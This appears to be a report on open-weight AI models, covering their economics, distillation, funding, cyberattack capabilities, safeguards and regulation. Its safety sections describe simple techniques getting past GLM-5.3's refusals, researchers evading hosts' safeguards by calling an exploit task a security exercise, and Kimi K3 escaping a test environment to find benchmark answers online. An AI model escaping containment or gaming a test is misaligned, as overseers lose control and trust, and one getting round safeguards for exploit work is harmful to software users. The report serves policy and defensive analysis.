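NVIDIA advertises Meta's Muse Glimmer to people who might buy its hardware, though it makes no money from downloads of the model. It quotes 20,000 tokens per second on a single graphics processor. A home user should not expect this speed from one agent. A dense 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up at least 15 GB, so an RTX 5090 can read all the weights only about 120 times a second. The advertised figure must include input tokens or tokens from many simultaneous requests.

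Amazon sells computing and chips, and Millward (2026) describes how Ergo fits into this business in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Customers can download the model, but they can also rent it through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, or use it in Kiro, Amazon's coding program. It generates over 400 tokens per second on Bedrock and reaches 2,200 in a limited preview on Amazon's newest Trainium chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that it was unclear how easily customers could run the model on other companies' chips at first. Even the smallest official file is 626 GB, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, so nearly everyone has to choose between cloud services.

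Cloud companies also profit from open-weight models that others develop. When OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in 2025, Amazon began offering them to its customers. Meta released Muse Spark Open on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as on Hugging Face (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*).

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) also advertises the model for Apple's Mac Studio. At 4 bits each, the model's 816 billion parameters take up 408 GB, so it needs the 512 GB version, which is well outside consumer hardware. The model gives people a reason to buy Apple's most expensive desktop without Apple having to train it.

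Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the company published its first model, with 975 billion parameters, "so that people can make it their own". Doing that takes computing power, which the company rents to customers through Tinker, a service for adapting models to their own work.

Other companies release open models to attract developers or investors, or to hurt a competitor. EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* describes the gpt-oss release as a move against Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Earlier that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Lambert adds that good benchmark scores help Chinese laboratories raise money and attract users by supporting the story that they are keeping up with the frontier.

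A licence can secure some of these benefits while limiting the losses. The terms for Qwen3.8-Max require attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Companies that earn over $50 million a year from hosting it or from coding assistants built on it need a separate agreement. These clauses stop a big rival from undercutting Alibaba with Alibaba's own model, without affecting people who run it on a single computer. Amazon also wrote its own licence for Ergo.

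The best-known models small enough to run at home come with fewer licence conditions. Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen4-35B-A3B and Muse Glimmer are all under Apache 2.0, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, calls Meta's choice a step up from its "janky" Llama licences. Companies evidently think they have less to lose by releasing a small model. Inkling 2 Small is an exception, because Thinking Machines planned an Apache licence for it even though it has 594 billion parameters.

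### The missing middle

These motives should lead companies to release very small and very large models. A model for gaming cards reaches many developers and costs little to train. A giant one attracts attention and brings in cloud customers, since hardly anyone can run it at home. A model of 60 or 70 billion parameters is too big for most home users, but rival hosts can run it cheaply enough to undercut the maker's own services.

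The releases only partly support this. In Thinking Machines' chart of coding scores for open-weight models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, most models have between 26 and 35 billion, and the only one labelled with a larger size is a preview called Ripple-65B. But several models are just above 100 billion, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with 124.5 billion, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with 125 billion and Edge0-145B. The gap therefore runs from about 35 to 100 billion parameters.

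Hardware may explain that gap as well as commercial incentives do. OpenAI sized gpt-oss-20b for a home computer with 16 GB of memory and gpt-oss-120b for a single data-centre chip with 80 GB. A 65-billion-parameter model takes up about 37 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, too much for a gaming card but less than half of what the data-centre chip can hold. Developers have little reason to build a model for a memory size between two common ones. Owners of machines with 48 or 64 GB therefore have to choose a model made for a smaller computer.

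In February, Lambert pointed to another shortage. Companies that build agents had told him they wanted small models specialised in particular repetitive tasks, at a fraction of the cost of a large general model. He wrote that few existed, although Qwen's small general models were excellent. In his mid-2026 essay, he expects the growing use of open-weight models for automation to attract more investment in such efficient models. Home users would benefit too, because these models would probably fit on their machines.

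### The dispute over distillation

Closed companies can keep their weights secret, but they can't sell a model without letting customers see its answers. A competitor can train on those answers, though terms of service usually forbid it. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

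In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not intentionally included OpenAI's output when training the model R1 was built on, although some of the web pages they used contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Critics of the closed companies point out that these firms trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission.

The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusation are enough to matter, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 written samples, a twentieth as many, to distil R1 into its smaller models. But the number doesn't show how much the copying helped. In February, Lambert thought constant distillation from the strongest closed models was probably much of the reason open laboratories could keep up, but that it was becoming less useful as developers relied more on reinforcement learning. By mid-2026 he was arguing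 that changing the rules on distillation would not decide the balance between open-weight and closed models.

Amazon's tests are consistent with this. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Opus 5.5 on a public test but trails it by 27 points on private tasks, which would be unexpected if distillation transferred most of what a closed model can do. Copying answers, or practising on similar questions, may raise benchmark scores more than it improves ordinary work.

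A complete ban would affect home users less than it might seem. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on the output of a larger model it owned, so nobody could object. Other companies could still distil their own large models or, where the licences permit it, each other's open-weight ones. But without the strongest closed models, the best available teachers would be a few months behind in ability, and the small models would lag somewhat too.

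### Can open releases go on being funded?

SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models match the first closed model of each new era in about half the time they took in the era before. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, which began the era of reasoning models, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. Another halving would bring the delay to about 2.4 months. But three eras are a small sample to extrapolate from, and closed companies have usually released a better model by the time open-weight models match the first one. Catching up quickly doesn't guarantee an income either. Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, but the SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for daily work.

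Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, which gives less support to the idea of steady acceleration. Epoch AI has also asked in a newsletter whether talent and distillation are enough for Chinese and open-weight developers to compete, but even with both, these developers would still need a source of income.

In February, Lambert thought that open-weight models would by far most likely stay six to nine months behind. In his mid-2026 essay, he expected the closed American laboratories to draw clearly ahead, mainly for economic reasons. He predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that their models would show the effects three to nine months later. If the trouble starts around the end of 2026, the slowdown should become visible between early and late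 2027.

The signs so far are mixed. In November, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that 31 investors had been revealed in a DeepSeek funding round of around 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), although its headline questioned whether the deal was complete. The story is one of several about DeepSeek listed with 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. According to another headline from that month, Chinese models still had to prove they could make money, even though customers had used them more than any other country's for 30 weeks in a row. DeepSeek's price rise in August and Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed could both be early signs of pressure to earn more.

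Models small enough to run at home are less exposed to such pressure than giant ones. Thinking Machines trained the first Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, with 41 billion active parameters. By the same method as before, that comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and $23 million, three times the estimate for Qwen2.5-32B. A company that could no longer afford to give away a giant model might still publish a small one as advertising. However, its small models would be worse if it also stopped making the large models used to train them.

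### Public and pooled money

Lambert expects new ways of funding open models to emerge as governments and companies come to see the risk of depending on a single supplier. Several already exist. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a five-year project at Ai2, the research institute behind the fully open OLMo models. OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and computing centres, has a budget of €37.4 million. India approved 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.2 billion, for a five-year national AI programme, but most of that pays for things other than training models.

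Any of these budgets could cover the computation for a model small enough to run at home. At India's subsidised price of 65 rupees an hour, 2.5 million processor-hours would cost about 160 million rupees, or less than $2 million, if the processors were as fast as an H100.

Keeping up with Alibaba would be much harder than training one model. Alibaba released a stronger home-sized model every four months in 2026, in April, August and December. At that rate, Ai2's project would have to produce fifteen models in five years, with about $10 million for each. The computation for one training run would cost about $7 million, leaving little for researchers, data and the many smaller experiments needed to improve on the previous model. Ai2 also spends money on things Alibaba doesn't attempt, such as publishing its training data.

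Several governments could pool their money and release models less often, which might suit hospitals and schools better than a new version every four months. Nvidia's contribution shows that companies may help to pay when they expect to sell the hardware. But a public project also needs a strong teacher model, and training one would cost several times as much as training the small model. Distilling a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would be cheaper, if its licence allowed that, but the public model would still depend on a company's decision to release its weights.

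## What changes for safety when an agent runs outside its developer's control?

Nobody can switch off Qwen3.8-27B, whose 4-bit file fits on a memory stick, the way Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Home users like that permanence, but it also leaves the developer with almost no way to stop someone from using the model to do harm.

### Safeguards that stay behind

A company that hosts a model can check requests, look for suspicious patterns across accounts, close those accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3, launched in August 2026, three protections: a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusals are part of the weights, and further training can remove them. Forkast warns that this can happen quickly.

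GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak to begin with. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had found a similar weakness in the previous model, GLM-5.2. That model's safeguards let it help agents develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

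Hosting companies don't always use the control they have. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used rented copies of GLM 5.3 to attack a web browser without triggering any provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's. They told the model it was a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. Someone who moved from these hosts to a private machine would have escaped very little supervision. Still, a host can tighten its checks after an incident or cut off a customer, and neither is possible with a downloaded copy.

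Accidents are also harder to correct. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. If a hosted model does this, its developer can retrain and replace it for every customer at once. Downloaded copies keep the fault until their owners replace them, and the owner may be the only person who could notice it.

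### What the strongest open-weight models can do

Most of the recent evidence is about hacking. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the fixes reach Firefox users, so an attacker can learn about a flaw while most people still have it. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

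The $1,000 excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including experiments to build a realistic test environment, and a real attacker would have to do some of that preparation too. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Anthropic reports that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations, had already built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

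British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, which takes a long series of steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. Real attackers have also used open-source agents, in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

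### Can a developer leave the dangerous parts out?

A developer that can't supervise a model after release can try to make it less dangerous beforehand. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for K3. The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

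On one test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. Independent results reported by Franzen reverse that order, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64% on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index and a DeepSeek V4.1-Flash model at 57%. Leaving attack material out of training probably has a limited effect, because exploiting a flaw depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve.

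Filtering seems to work better on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. After 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, the models still lacked much of this knowledge. Safeguards added after the original training failed much sooner. But the filtered models could use the missing information when someone put it in their input. An agent with a search tool may find that information by itself, so filtering protects less well against an agent than against a chatbot.

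### Large models and home models

The models in these tests are far too big for consumer hardware. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, would need 160 GB at 4 bits, more than any consumer machine has. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. An attacker would usually have to rent the model from a host, which can see the requests, or rent servers from a company that at least knows who is paying. Neither company is involved when someone runs a model on their own gaming card.

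In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that privately run agents could transform cybercrime because criminals could use them at every stage of a break-in. Running GLM-5.2 privately takes a server, but Qwen3.8-27B nearly matched GLM-5.2's general score in August. If hacking ability rises with general ability, a gaming graphics card could already run a model that hacks nearly as well as GLM-5.2.

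A model small enough for consumer hardware probably can't quite match the largest models at hacking, because small models know fewer facts and tend to fall further behind on long tasks, such as breaking into a network. The government tests described here don't settle the matter, since they looked at very large models. OpenAI did test gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a 128 GB desktop. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The copy still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. This is the right kind of test for open weights, but the result is more than a year old, and Qwen4-35B-A3B is far more capable than gpt-oss-120b was.

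If a model small enough to run at home did have the skill, slow hardware wouldn't be much of an obstacle. At average rental prices for Qwen3.8-27B, $1,000 pays for about 8,000 of the 40-round tasks in the earlier example, which an RTX 5090 could finish in about three weeks. GLM 5.3 probably costs more per token. If so, the Firefox attacks used fewer tokens than this estimate assumes, and the card would need less time.

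### Why openness can also make people safer

Epoch AI's experiment helped defenders. The researchers told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that the most recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in the next version of Firefox. Independent researchers can do this work on a closed model only if its owner allows it, and the owner can change the model before anyone repeats the experiment. With downloaded weights, they can also look inside the model, as Jha did by removing experts.

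Openness also helps defenders whom a company hasn't selected for access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations it trusted, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai argues that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have such tools too. According to Axios, the company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release, agree that the model can help defenders. A volunteer who maintains a small program can also use an open model to check new code before publishing it and exposing it to attackers.

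Privacy matters for safety work as well. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts private hosting among the benefits of open-weight models. A bank's security team may not want to send a list of the bank's weaknesses to an outside company. Monitoring also reduces privacy for people who have done nothing wrong, because a company can only catch attackers by examining everyone's requests.

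The last argument is that if only a few companies offer capable agents, they and their governments decide who may use them, as the order against Fable 5 showed. Home models limit that power only partly, because they are weaker than commercial ones.

### The rules in the United States, Europe and China

American rules barely apply to open-weight releases. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), led to a scheme under which companies can give the government a model up to 30 days before launch. The scheme is voluntary, and the government can't block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). The detailed framework covers only closed models and says that nothing in it restricts open ones after release, according to *Inside Trump's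 AI framework* (Axios, 2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials have told companies they may extend the framework to open-weight models.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have such different life cycles that treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. This is a good argument against applying rules for hosted services to downloaded files, but a weaker one against testing before release, which matters more for open weights because nobody can recall them.

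A voluntary American review wouldn't reach most of the companies concerned, however, because they are Chinese. By October 2026 the United States was restricting Chinese open-weight models through measures such as procurement bans, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. It had not banned the models outright or put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It is hardest to track on private computers. Restrictions on publishing weights might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but would include speech protections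 in any licensing system.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category the law presumes a model falls into if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

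China hasn't settled on a policy. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster points out that the government regulates hosted services closely and could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, so it evidently found the risks of releases such as Kimi K3 acceptable. The government may become stricter. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Such limits could affect home users everywhere, because so many of the models they run are Chinese.

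### Why rules based on computing power miss home models

The EU's threshold catches large models much more easily than small ones. By the formula given earlier, training takes about 6 operations per active parameter for each token:

tokens needed to reach the threshold = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × active parameters)

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
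| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 62 trillion |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | about 3 billion | about 560 trillion |

If trained on 45 trillion tokens, as Thinking Machines' first Inkling was, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be far above the threshold and Qwen3.8-27B somewhat below it. A mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters would be far below it. Lowering the threshold enough to include such a model would also bring in many harmless ones. The formula also leaves out the training of a teacher model, though much of a small model's skill may come from its teacher.

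Rules for cloud companies or chip exports have a similar limit. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A cloud company could check the identity of a customer who rents enough servers to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a shop can't tell which buyer of a gaming card will use it for an attack. For models that run at home, rules can mainly target the developer before release or the crime itself.

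### Does the lag give defenders enough time?

Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and models that run at home trail by longer, so society gets some warning. Anthropic used this argument when it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. Trusted defenders could look for flaws first, and Z.ai didn't publish a model with similar abilities until August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model with selected security partners.

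Whether this is enough depends on how long the defenders' work takes:

time to spare = lag − time to find flaws − time to fix them − time until users install the fixes

Suppose open-weight models lag the restricted model by five months, and defenders need two months to find the flaws and two to fix them. Most users then have to install the fixes within a month to be protected in time. If they take that month but the lag shrinks to four months, they are exposed for a month. AISI estimates that the lag in hacking ability has fallen from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven. A head start doesn't protect software whose maintainers never got access to the restricted model, or old devices that nobody updates.

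The Firefox attacks show that a lead of several months no longer helps once an open-weight model can turn published fixes into exploits, because each new fix gives attackers another chance to build an exploit before users update. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, while GLM 5.3 needed between half a day and two days to build an exploit. Ament and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep fixes secret until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster.

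Defenders would also have too little time to prepare if an open-weight developer reached a dangerous ability first, or if someone stole a closed model's weights. Some dangers have no quick remedy. A browser company can repair its program in days, but better protection against a new disease could take years, so a lag of a few months would help much less there.

Defenders have some extra time before home-sized models catch up with large open-weight ones. In the two cases described earlier, roughly matching the larger model took about two months and about seven months. Seven months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights would be around the end of March 2027. Hacking ability may take longer than general ability to reach small models, but defenders who count on cloud companies to notice an attacker shouldn't plan on having much more than those seven months.
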